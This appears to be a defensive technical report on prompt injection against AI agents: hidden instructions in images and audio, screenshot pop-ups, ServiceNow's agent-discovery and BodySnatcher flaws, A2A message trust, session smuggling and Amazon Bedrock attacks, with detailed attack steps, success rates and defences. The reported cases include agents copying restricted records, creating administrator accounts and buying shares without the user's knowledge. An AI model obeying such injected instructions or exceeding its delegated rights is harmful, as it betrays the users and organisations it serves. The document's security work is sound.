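Three of the models could use tools. To steal calendar entries, a recording had to make the model read the calendar and then send an email. This worked in 95 percent of trials on Ultravox, 83 percent on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 percent on Voxtral-Mini. The attack succeeded less often on Voxtral-Mini because the model frequently asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

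The program needs the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Microsoft and Mistral publish these for some of their voice models. Chen and colleagues took recordings that had worked on local copies and sent them to hosted voice agents from both companies. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58 percent of attempts on Microsoft's agent, 65 percent on one Mistral agent and 41 percent on another, Voxtral-Small. Voxtral-Small has the same audio component as the local model but a different language model. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore not be enough to protect it if the maker has published a closely related model.

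It is uncertain how noticeable the echo is, because Chen and colleagues measured the distortion against a copy of the recording with natural echo added rather than the clean original. They also submitted the recordings as files, whereas playing one across a meeting room would add real echo and noise. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) deals with live conversation, where the attacker overlays the user's speech with a signal that people take for harmless noise.

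### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, much as an employee does. The agent's software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a place to click or text to type, and the software carries this out and takes another screenshot. This is useful for old accounting programs and supplier portals that offer no other connection. But anything on the screen, including advertisements and pop-ups, becomes part of the model's input.

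Malicious text in a screenshot can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the competing browser maker Brave, describe how Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, is vulnerable to such text. Visible text can also deceive agents. *VPI-Bench* placed malicious instructions on interactive copies of five widely used platforms, in 306 test cases. On certain platforms, the instructions deceived agents that work from the screen in up to 51 percent of cases and browser agents in up to 100 percent.

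Most tests of visual prompt injection use instructions that openly state the attacker's aim. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pop-ups that look ordinary, such as a notice that the session has expired and the user should sign in again. The button leads to a harmful address that is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so neither the agent nor a filter that inspects the screenshot can judge it.

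The team combined six pop-ups with copies of ten real websites and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a false sign-in page and granting a permission. Without a defence, the agent that saw only screenshots completed the harmful action in 92.0 percent of runs. An agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields, with labels but no link addresses, did so in 89.3 percent.

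Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and larger commercial models may be less vulnerable. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic figures that put the success rate of browser injections at 49.36 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In a case reported in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 called a fake dialog box suspicious and ignored it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated it as a genuine security prompt and clicked "Authorize".

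These results don't show how a current commercial model would handle the sign-in notice. Real websites end sessions and ask people to sign in again, so an agent that refused every such request would often fail at its job.

### What an attacker could do with the scanned invoice

The simplest visual attack on the invoice workflow is still to add instructions in small print, which the reading agent obeys. An attack whose instructions appear only when the image is shrunk is harder to discover afterwards, because a clerk who opens the original scan will see nothing wrong.

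It is also harder to carry out, because a supplier sees little of what happens inside the manufacturer's system, whereas Trail of Bits could send test images to a product and study the results. The supplier might still guess correctly if the manufacturer uses a common product. Anamorpher hides text in dark areas, but a typical invoice is mostly white, so the supplier would probably need a dark logo or a photograph of the goods.

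The hidden content can also be data, such as a bank account number placed so that the model reads it as the supplier's. An account number on an invoice would not normally trigger an injection filter.

An injected instruction may leave few traces. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a $500 invoice. Injected text makes it report a total of $50. The agent still summarises the invoice and makes no extra tool calls, so a check on which tools it used, and in what order, would find nothing unusual.

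The manufacturer's best protection against false values is still to check the amount against the purchase order and pay only to the account on file. This works whether the false value came from small print, resizing or altered pixels. It doesn't help with a new supplier, whose bank details may first reach the company on that invoice.

### Showing people what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. The accounts department would then have to reject some high-resolution scans and ask the supplier for a smaller file. The supplier's software might shrink the image, but the clerk and the model would at least receive the same one.

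If a system transforms an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the result, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The company does not consider switching to a seemingly safer resizing method a robust solution, because many methods can be attacked.

A preview of the shrunken image exposes words that appear during shrinking. It does little against CrossMPI, whose images still look like the original photograph, or against an echo in a recording. It also requires someone to look, and nobody does when an invoice arrives in an automated mailbox. The system would have to store the shrunken version and show it to whoever later approves the payment.

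### Extracting text and looking for injections

Software can extract text from an image and run it through the same injection filter used for emails. It has to read the version the model receives, because a filter that reads only the original scan will miss text that appears when the image is later processed.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, compares an image with nine smaller copies and rejects it if the copies consistently contain text that the full-size image lacks. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent. After the team improved the attack using images that had evaded ScaleGuard, the detector reduced the success rate from 42.5 to 15.0 percent on 40 new images.

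ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test, but 70 images are too few to predict its effect on a busy accounts department. Even if it wrongly rejected one invoice in a hundred, it would get through 70 without a mistake about half the time. Reading each image ten times also takes time and computing power.

A text detector can't find an attack that contains no text, and it has trouble with text that looks normal. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against their pop-ups, first with fixed wording and then with an attacker who could use the defence's feedback to revise the pop-up as many as ten times. The figures below show how often the screenshot-only agent completed the harmful action.

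| Defence | Fixed pop-ups | Revised pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector of malicious pages | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which combines image statistics with extracted text | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard did well against fixed pop-ups partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the attacker could alter by changing the background.

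The team then trained WARD-2B on its own attack pages. The detector stopped every fixed attack after this training, but it also flagged 38.9 percent of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 percent for the browser agent. It had mostly learned to flag pop-ups, whether or not they were harmful. A company could accept these false alarms for an agent that works in one internal program where pop-ups are rare, but not for one that must use many suppliers' websites.

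### Random resizing, noise and compression

Another approach is to alter the file before the model receives it, to try to destroy whatever the attacker put there. How well this works depends on the attack. Of the defenses Yang and colleagues tested against CrossMPI, SmoothVLM worked best. It runs the model on several copies of an image with random parts masked and combines the answers. This reduced the attack's success rate to below 5 percent on two of the three image collections and below 10 percent on the third. The success rate was between 6 and 25 percent with JPEG compression, and between 5 and 39 percent with random resizing and padding. They did not include Qwen2.5-VL in this test or adapt the attack to SmoothVLM.

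Zhao and colleagues tried similar measures against letters hidden in textures, with almost no effect. The attack succeeded on 68 percent of images without a defence and on 67 to 69 percent after resampling, blurring, compression or random masking. The difference from CrossMPI makes sense because that attack depends on small pixel changes, which these measures easily damage, while the hidden letters are large shapes that remain visible in a blurred image. Random resizing would probably spoil many of Trail of Bits' images because they are built for one set of weights, but Trail of Bits does not report testing this.

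Masking is also a poor fit for invoices, because one masked digit makes an account number useless, whereas a model can recognise a sheep with a quarter of the picture missing. The company would pay for several model runs per page and then have to resolve any differences between their results.

Attacks hidden in audio are no easier to defend against. Chen and colleagues tried to detect their attack recordings by distorting them, for example by resampling or filtering, and checking how much the model's output changed. This worked only slightly better than guessing. Adding a warning to the prompt, with examples of injections, lowered most attack success rates by less than 7 percentage points. The warning may have helped so little because the attack pushes the model directly towards a chosen output without relying on persuasion.

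The best detector in the study compared how strongly the recording and the user's request influenced the output. It caught 93 percent of the malicious recordings, but only 69 percent when the attacker aimed for a weaker influence, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a hosted voice agent depends on the provider to install it.

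### Requiring approval for actions that follow from an image

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, and advises that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. That confirmation would have interrupted the calendar theft before the email tool ran. The rule works however the attacker hid the text, as does the confirmation that Salesforce now requires for emails.

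The software has to apply the rule for the rest of the session, since the image stays in the prompt. It also has to track the content from one agent to another, using information-flow control. In the invoice workflow, the payment agent never receives the scan, so a rule that checked only that agent's inputs would let the transfer through.

Applied strictly, the rule requires a person to approve every payment, because every payment follows from a scanned invoice. The manufacturer could limit approval to invoices from new suppliers and those whose amount or bank account differs from its records. This limit saves work but relies on the records being right.

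DeAction uses a second model, rather than a person, to check whether each action fits the user's task. In Zhang and colleagues' test on harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only agent. It also let most of the revised pop-ups through.

A clerk may also miss a false account number, because they expect to pay this supplier and the request looks normal. The approval screen should therefore show the original scan, the image the model received and the bank details on file side by side, and highlight any differences.

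## ServiceNow: false identities and agents that recruit stronger agents

In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found weaknesses that allowed two attacks on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that large companies use to run their help desks and keep internal records. One attack got past an approval step because the wrong person could give the approval. In the other, a user with hardly any permissions could use a support ticket to make a powerful agent act on their behalf. AppOmni sells software for monitoring ServiceNow's agents, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but it published enough detail for readers to check its reasoning.

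### A support ticket that enlisted a second agent

Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, comes with ready-made agents. Costello deployed two: one that reads and categorises incident tickets, and the Record Management agent, which can read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the chat channel he put them in. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

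As this user, Costello filed a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to copy in the text of a restricted ticket before continuing its work, and to find another agent if it could not do this alone. ServiceNow's access rules prevented the user from opening the restricted ticket directly. When the administrator had the ticket-reading agent process the user's ticket, that agent enlisted the Record Management agent, which copied the restricted text into the user's ticket.

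AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the injected text makes one agent pass the attacker's task to another agent, usually a more powerful one. In further tests, Costello made agents give a malicious user the administrator role. On an installation with outgoing mail, Costello also made agents email the contents of records to an outside address.

The attack relies on agent discovery, a feature that lets agents find each other even if no administrator has linked them in a workflow. When a task needs another agent, an orchestrator in the background searches for the most suitable one. Discovery has three conditions, and ServiceNow's defaults met all of them:

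- The language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents have to be in the same team. ServiceNow grouped agents into a team automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- The recruited agent has to be discoverable. ServiceNow switched this setting on whenever an administrator published an agent.

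By default, Now Assist agents ran with the rights of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator. If the recruited agent had run with the ticket author's rights instead, the attacker would have gained little by recruiting it. The access rules worked as intended, checking the request against the administrator's rights and allowing it. The Record Management agent was therefore a confused deputy, using the administrator's rights to carry out the attacker's request.

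ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test, but AppOmni does not state whether Costello had set it to block attacks. In July 2025, according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the feature detected and logged attempts, and blocking the response was optional. The test therefore does not show whether blocking would have stopped the attack. By March 2026, ServiceNow had made blocking the default for attempts of at least medium severity, except in custom skills, which administrators have to configure themselves.

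ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents' behaviour was intended, and it changed its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI but "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", which he found alarming. ServiceNow has a point, since agents can't cooperate unless some of them can find others. But ServiceNow also chose the defaults, and a warning in the documentation helps only administrators who read it and change their settings.

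### BodySnatcher: an outsider acting as any user

The ticket attack required an account and an administrator who would process the ticket. BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) required neither.

The flaw was in the connection between outside services and Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows fixed scripts for jobs such as filing a ticket or resetting a password. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. To make this safe, ServiceNow has to check that a message comes from a genuine integration, which it can do with a stored password. It then has to identify the employee who wrote the message through account linking, which matches a person on the outside service to a ServiceNow account.

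ServiceNow later added integrations for AI agents, including outside agents that communicate through A2A. AppOmni found both checks faulty in these integrations. The password was the same for every customer and never changed, so anyone who knew it could send messages to any company where the integrations were active. Account linking required only an email address. An attacker with the shared password and an administrator's address could therefore act as that administrator without passing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

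So far, this is an ordinary authentication flaw that could occur in a product without AI. AppOmni considers its impact fairly small by itself. An attacker could message the help desk under an administrator's name, for example to request an account for a contractor, but the replies went to a preset address the attacker didn't control. AppOmni may be underestimating the impact on a company whose chatbot can reset passwords or order hardware, but each script could still do only what its developer had written.

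The agents removed that limit. Outside agents are meant to send tasks through ServiceNow's A2A interface, which requires an account. But that interface only reformats requests and puts them in the chatbot's queue, and Costello could place a similar request there through the chatbot's own interface without logging in. The request started an internal script that runs agents. Any active agent would run if the supposed user had the necessary permissions, although AppOmni says the general belief was that an agent ran only in channels where an administrator had deployed it.

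Costello again used the Record Management agent, which every customer received with the Now Assist AI Agents application. One of the agent's tools could create a record in any table, and ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records. Acting as an administrator, Costello had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal "Forgot Password?" function and logged in.

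Assigning the role required the new account's identifier, which Costello could not see because the replies went elsewhere. He therefore used one message to ask the agent to create the account and assign the role. After creating the account, the agent had the identifier in its context.

The tool for creating records was in supervised execution. Costello could not see the approval requests either, but he could still approve them. He waited eight to ten seconds and sent an approval under the same false identity, once for the account and once for the role.

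Requiring single sign-on for the final login would not have been enough. AppOmni points out that an attacker could instruct the agent to enable direct login or to create an interface that requires no login.

### The fix and the record on exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts, while companies that host the software themselves had to install an update. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. AppOmni published the ticket attack in November, by which time the stronger agent in that demonstration may already have been gone from customers' systems.

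MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, dates from 12 January and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes what the agents added better than it describes the false login.

ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US agency CISA's assessment in MITRE's entry, dated 14 January 2026, also lists exploitation as "none". But an attack would have been hard to find afterwards. Costello told the news site TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user who started the conversation. An investigator would have to check the transaction logs for unfamiliar IP addresses and look for new accounts with outside email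 addresses.

Costello also told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow supplied the agent by default. According to his technical account, however, the agent came with a particular application, and only some versions of that application had the flaw.

### The intersection rule for delegated rights

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for when an agent has broader permissions when it acts than those granted at the start of the task. In the ticket attack, a request to process one ticket became permission to read another and copy its text.

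To prevent this, the system should allow an action only if the requester and the agent are both permitted to take it and the task requires it.

Suppose ticket 1 is the restricted ticket and ticket 2 belongs to the attacker. The administrator asks the reading agent to summarise ticket 2.

```
Administrator        R = {read 1, read 2, write 2, assign roles}
Reading agent        A = {read 1, read 2}
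Record agent         B = {read 1, read 2, write 2}
Task                 T = {read 2}

With discovery       R ∩ (A ∪ B) = {read 1, read 2, write 2}
With the rule        R ∩ A ∩ T   = {read 2}
```

Without the rule, an attacker who controls the reading agent can also use the record agent's tools, because discovery in effect combines the rights of the whole team. The attacker can then copy ticket 1 into ticket 2. With the rule, the reading agent can read only ticket 2.

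The rule also has to apply when one agent recruits another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent delegating part of its task pass on only the permissions that part requires. In the example, the record agent would receive at most R ∩ A ∩ T ∩ B, which is still {read 2}. Under this rule, a handover cannot add rights, however powerful the recruited agent is.

T is the hardest set to define. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may learn which resources it needs only after it has started work. Some systems in their survey derive permissions from the task description or the agent's proposed plan. If they rely on untrusted text to do this, an attacker can help decide what the task requires. Conseca, one of the systems surveyed, therefore derives its policies only from context that its designers have marked as trusted.

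OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a way to enforce T once it exists. The system creates a token for the task, tied to the agent and the user who started it. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action.

### How far ServiceNow's role masking goes

ServiceNow introduced part of the intersection rule in December 2025. According to ServiceNow employee Victor Chen, administrators now have to set up "role masking" for agents that run with the requester's rights. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* says that the agent gets only those of the requester's roles that are also on a list approved for the agent.

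ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that the masks apply in sequence. Suppose an administrator with roles for tickets, personnel files and user accounts starts a workflow approved for tickets and personnel files. If the workflow calls an agent approved only for tickets, the agent runs with the ticket role alone. The documentation describes the sequence from workflow to agent to tool but does not mention agents recruited through discovery, so a company that uses discovery should test that case itself.

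Roles are also much broader than tasks. A role that lets an agent read tickets usually covers both tickets in the example, so masking gives R ∩ A but only approximates T. Masking would have prevented an agent with a ticket role from creating administrators, but not necessarily from copying one ticket into another.

An administrator can also leave R out. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes an option to run an agent as an "AI user" with its own fixed roles, so that it can do things the requester cannot. Role masking does not apply to these agents.

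The Australian Signals Directorate guidance illustrates the danger with a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to do so. Fixed roles are safer when the agent has one narrow function, such as unlocking the requester's own account, and the tool's code prevents it from doing anything else.

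ServiceNow has also restricted who may start an agent. New installations deny access to any agent that has no explicit access rule, while customers upgrading older installations have to opt in. This would not have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator was allowed to start both agents.

### Accounting for who wrote the text

The intersection rule stops the ticket attack when the agent only has to summarise ticket 2. But suppose the administrator asks the record agent to find similar tickets and add a note to ticket 2 explaining how the help desk solved them. The task now requires more rights:

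```
Task                 T = {read 1, read 2, write 2}
Effective rights     R ∩ B ∩ T = {read 1, read 2, write 2}
```

The agent needs no extra rights to follow an instruction hidden in ticket 2 to copy all of ticket 1. The requester, the agent and the task all pass the check. The rule doesn't cover the source of the instruction, so it doesn't block one from someone who isn't allowed to read ticket 1.

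One solution is to include the author's rights in the intersection:

```
Author of ticket 2   W = {read 2, write 2}
Effective rights     R ∩ B ∩ T ∩ W = {read 2, write 2}
```

This is the NCSC article's rule of thumb, under which the agent's privileges drop to the author's. It stops the copying but also blocks the administrator's legitimate search, because the agent can no longer read ticket 1.

Zhou and Zhang suggest letting information an agent finds influence its decisions without giving the agent new authority. The agent could then search for the fault described in ticket 2, but the description would not authorise it to disclose ticket 1. They also treat reading a document and transmitting it as separate permissions.

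Software can enforce part of this by comparing who can read each record. Only the administrator can read ticket 1, but both the administrator and the author can read ticket 2. The system would allow text to be copied only if everyone who can read the destination can also read the source. Because the author cannot read ticket 1, the system would block copying from ticket 1 to ticket 2, regardless of whose instruction caused it. The agent could still read ticket 1 and show the administrator what it found.

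This is a simple form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would mix the labels in forbidden ways. The system also has to label anything the agent writes after reading ticket 1, because a summary can reveal as much as a copy. This makes the administrator's request less convenient, because someone with the authority to release the solution has to approve the note before the author can see it.

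None of these checks helps if the system misidentifies the requester. In BodySnatcher, R was an administrator's set of rights, but an outsider was using them. Limiting what agents can do still helps in that case. If no agent can create accounts or assign roles, someone impersonating an administrator cannot use an agent to do so.

### Supervised execution

Supervised execution could have stopped the ticket attack. An administrator who had asked the agent to categorise a ticket would have seen a request to overwrite its description with text from another ticket. OpenAI recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A request that only named the Record Management agent would be easy to approve by mistake, especially for someone tired of approving dozens of routine requests.

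AppOmni notes that the ticket attack works only when tools run without approval. It is unclear whether this was the default for the tool that updated records, but the same agent's tool for creating records was supervised in the BodySnatcher demonstration. If ServiceNow supplied both tools as supervised, the three discovery defaults alone would not have allowed the ticket attack, because someone would also have had to turn off supervision for the update tool.

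A system-wide override can also cancel supervision of a dangerous tool without changing the tool's own settings. When an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools without approval. The override is off by default, and AppOmni recommends leaving it off.

BodySnatcher shows that requiring approval offers no protection if the attacker can give it. Costello sent the request and the approval through the same channel under the same identity, so the approval did not show that an administrator had seen the request. For sensitive actions, the approver should have to log in to ServiceNow separately and confirm the action there. An attacker who knew only an email address and the shared password could not do that.

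### Smaller teams and fewer agents

AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one purpose. In the set example, this removes B from the rights available to an attacker who controls the reading agent. The agent could still read ticket 1 but could not write its contents into ticket 2. The company loses some of the convenience of discovery, because an administrator must decide in advance which agents may work together.

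Separate teams of agents don't help if a single task needs both an agent that reads and one that writes, as in the search for similar tickets. They also would not have stopped BodySnatcher, because Costello's request went directly to the Record Management agent, without another agent having to find it.

Removing unused agents helps against both attacks. An attacker using BodySnatcher could run an active agent that the company had never deployed, and discovery gives attackers more options when more agents are available. The number of agents can grow quickly. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* quotes ServiceNow's offer of "thousands of prebuilt AI agents".

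ServiceNow flags agents unused for more than 90 days, and AppOmni recommends reviewing these and deactivating or deleting them. Companies should give powerful agents a first review sooner than that. AppOmni also recommends requiring approval before employees deploy a new agent, because they can build one as powerful as the Record Management agent that ServiceNow removed.

### Stronger account linking

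Multi-factor authentication during account linking would have stopped BodySnatcher before any agent ran. AppOmni prefers authenticator apps to text messages, which attackers can intercept by taking over a phone number. It also warns that changing the account-linking option in ServiceNow is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also issue the challenge and check the response.

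Giving each customer a different password for the integrations would also have helped, since a password stolen from one company would not work at another. But an attacker with one company's password could still impersonate any of its users if the only other thing required was an email address.

Stronger account linking would not have prevented the ticket attack. The low-privileged user and the administrator were both logged in to their own accounts. The system correctly identified who had written the ticket but did not use that information to determine what the agents could do.

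## The Agent2Agent protocol: what can be trusted in a message from another agent

In the ServiceNow ticket attack, one administrator could have changed the settings of both agents. Companies also connect agents that come from different makers or that a supplier runs, and in those cases there may be no one who controls both sides. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for these connections. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project.

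The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations as supporters of the Agent2Agent protocol, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Most of the weaknesses below come from how the receiving agent treats a message, so they also affect agents connected in other ways.

### How two agents exchange a task

Suppose the manufacturer bought its ledger agent and payment agent from different vendors and connects them through A2A. The ledger agent is the client, which asks for work, and the payment agent is the remote agent, which does it. A typical exchange under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* goes as follows.

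1. The ledger agent's software fetches the payment agent's card, a file with its name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. The card is at a fixed path on the payment agent's server. An administrator can also enter its address by hand or take it from a catalogue.
2. The ledger agent sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
3. The payment agent opens a task with a unique ID. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorization, and the ledger agent replies with another message.
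4. The payment agent returns its results and closes the task.

Related tasks share a context ID, which an agent may use to keep earlier messages in the model's prompt.

A client choosing among several agents compares their cards. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that the cards describe skills only by names, tags and examples, so developers must either write their own matching rules or have a model do the matching. If a model does it, the text of every card goes into its prompt, and an instruction hidden in a card's description can take effect before the client and that card's agent exchange any messages.

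### What version 1.0 requires

Systems in production must encrypt their connections, preferably with version 1.3 or later of TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. The client should check the remote agent's TLS certificate, which ties a server to a domain name. The remote agent must authenticate the caller and check its permissions on every request, but A2A leaves those permissions for each agent's maker to define.

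Signing an Agent Card is optional in A2A. The protocol recommends but does not require that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, so a product can conform to A2A without doing so. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that developers using the AG2 framework have to turn on signing and verification separately. Without verification, a client could accept an altered card that sends its requests to another host or removes the login requirement.

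The payment agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Its software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, and calculates a signature from that text and the private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has changed even one character of the network address, the check fails.

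The signature may also include a web address where the client can find the public key. An attacker can therefore write a card for a fake payment agent, sign it with their own key and link to the matching public key. A client that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid, so Ghumare treats a valid signature only as evidence that the card is intact. The client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

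The Agent Card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. Encryption protects those messages only while they travel between the two computers. Add-ons such as the one described in HumanAssisted's *A2A Interoperability* sign individual tasks and results, so an auditor or a third agent could check them later.

### Four properties of a message

Suppose small print on a scanned invoice has made the ledger agent adopt a thief's account number. The ledger agent's software signs this approval and sends it to the payment agent:

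```
From        ledger agent
Invoice     2058
Amount      8,400 euros
Pay to      account number from the scan
Signature   valid
```

The payment agent's software could ask four questions about it:

| Question | How to check | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Signature, or login on an encrypted connection | The ledger agent |
| Has anyone altered it? | Signature | No |
| May the sender ask for this? | Permission rules | Yes, the ledger agent may approve invoices of this size |
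| Is the content true and safe to act on? | Comparison with the supplier's record | No, the account belongs to a thief |

The signature proves that software with the ledger agent's key signed this message and that nobody has changed it since. The account number was already wrong when the software signed it, so better cryptography would not catch the error.

A signature also doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker who copies a genuine approval can send it again, which is called a replay attack. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) recommends using timestamps and unique message IDs to defend against this. A2A gives each message an ID, but receiving agents don't have to use it to detect duplicates. To avoid paying the supplier twice, the payment agent's software needs its own record of the invoices it has paid.

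One of Google's own projects had a flaw because the system treated the sender's identity as permission. РБК-Україна's *Експерти б'ють на сполох* reports that the company Pillar Security found it in the code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents. The repository had a public bot with few rights and another bot with many. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the public bot write a comment containing the tag that starts the powerful one. The public bot's account counted as a collaborator, so the system treated the tag as a developer's request. The powerful bot could then read access tokens.

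Google fixed the flaw but paid no reward, arguing that an attacker would still need social engineering and a maintainer's final approval. A signature on the comment would not have helped, because the public bot really had written it.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found similar problems in systems used by JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies, according to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026). In the attacks he describes, one agent passes on a malicious instruction as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out without properly checking its origin. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between systems to reach something behind another protocol.

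*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers the passing of malicious commands between agents a form of prompt injection. That describes how the attacker gets in, but the handover adds a further problem, because the second agent might have refused the same command if the attacker had sent it directly.

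The flaws ranged in severity from 2.7 out of 10 in a Rapid7 tool to 8 in Google's tool for connecting agents to databases. The Google flaw was largely an ordinary web weakness, in which the tool followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking them. Both companies have fixed their tools.

### Session smuggling: extra instructions in an ongoing exchange

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious remote agent could do to a client that contacts it through A2A. The client was a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. It passed requests for market news to the remote agent, a research assistant that the team had made malicious.

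In the first demonstration, the user asked to see their portfolio and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. Before delivering the briefing, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers disclosed its system instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the briefing request and the final answer, but in an ordinary chat window the user would probably have seen only the briefing.

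In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" before the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge. The attacker was assumed to know about the buying tool, which the first attack could have revealed.

In what Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious agent reads each of the client agent's answers and adapts its next message, which a malicious document cannot do because its text is fixed. The attack requires the client to connect to the malicious agent and remember earlier turns. It can cause an unauthorized purchase only if the client also has a tool that can make purchases without approval.

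The team considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It found no flaw in A2A itself and has not seen the attack used in the wild. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

One defence the team proposes is to compare each message with the user's original request and end the session if the topic drifts. This might catch the share purchase, which has little to do with a request for news, but it could easily miss the questions in the first demonstration, because a researcher might reasonably ask about a client's investments before writing a market briefing.

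### Amazon Bedrock: a user's message to a specialist agent

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* examines Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building teams of agents. The attacker was only a user of the application's chatbot and did not control any agent.

The team attacked Amazon's sample application for managing energy use. It has a supervisor agent and three specialists for consumption forecasts, solar panels and peak demand. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts. The team turned off two protections: pre-processing, which checks a request before the agents handle it, and Guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs.

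The attack had four stages:

1. The team sent a test message to find out how the application distributes requests. Either the supervisor handles them all, or a router sends simple ones directly to a specialist.
2. It asked the supervisor what the specialists could do. The supervisor's prompt contained an instruction not to disclose its agents, but a request for general descriptions got around it.
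3. It wrote a message for one specialist. When the supervisor handled all requests, the team told it to forward the text without changing it.
4. The specialist carried out the instructions in the message.

The specialists disclosed a paraphrase of their instructions and detailed descriptions of their tools. The solar panel agent also created a support ticket for a refund and free credits, using a tool meant for panel faults that the system could not resolve automatically. The demonstration ended with the ticket, so an attacker would still have needed a person or another agent to approve the refund.

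In that case, the solar panel agent received a genuine message from its supervisor, so checking the sender would not have stopped the attack. Bedrock's prompt-attack Guardrail stopped every attack when the team turned it on. The team and Amazon also confirmed that pre-processing blocks these attacks when properly configured.

This is a good reason to turn both protections on. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a persistent attacker, because the team designed its messages for an application without them. When Zhang and colleagues tested other filters, attackers who could revise their pop-ups got past those filters much more often.

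### How often injections spread between agents

Before these demonstrations, researchers were already studying how injections spread. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) summarises work by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent infects others through ordinary messages, much like an epidemic.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests 14 ways to attack a system of six agents. The attacker could plant content for the agents to read but did not control any of them. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31 percent of cases, and attacks that cascaded from one agent to others succeeded in 28 percent. The group of attacks that includes instructions in responses from outside services succeeded in 43 percent.

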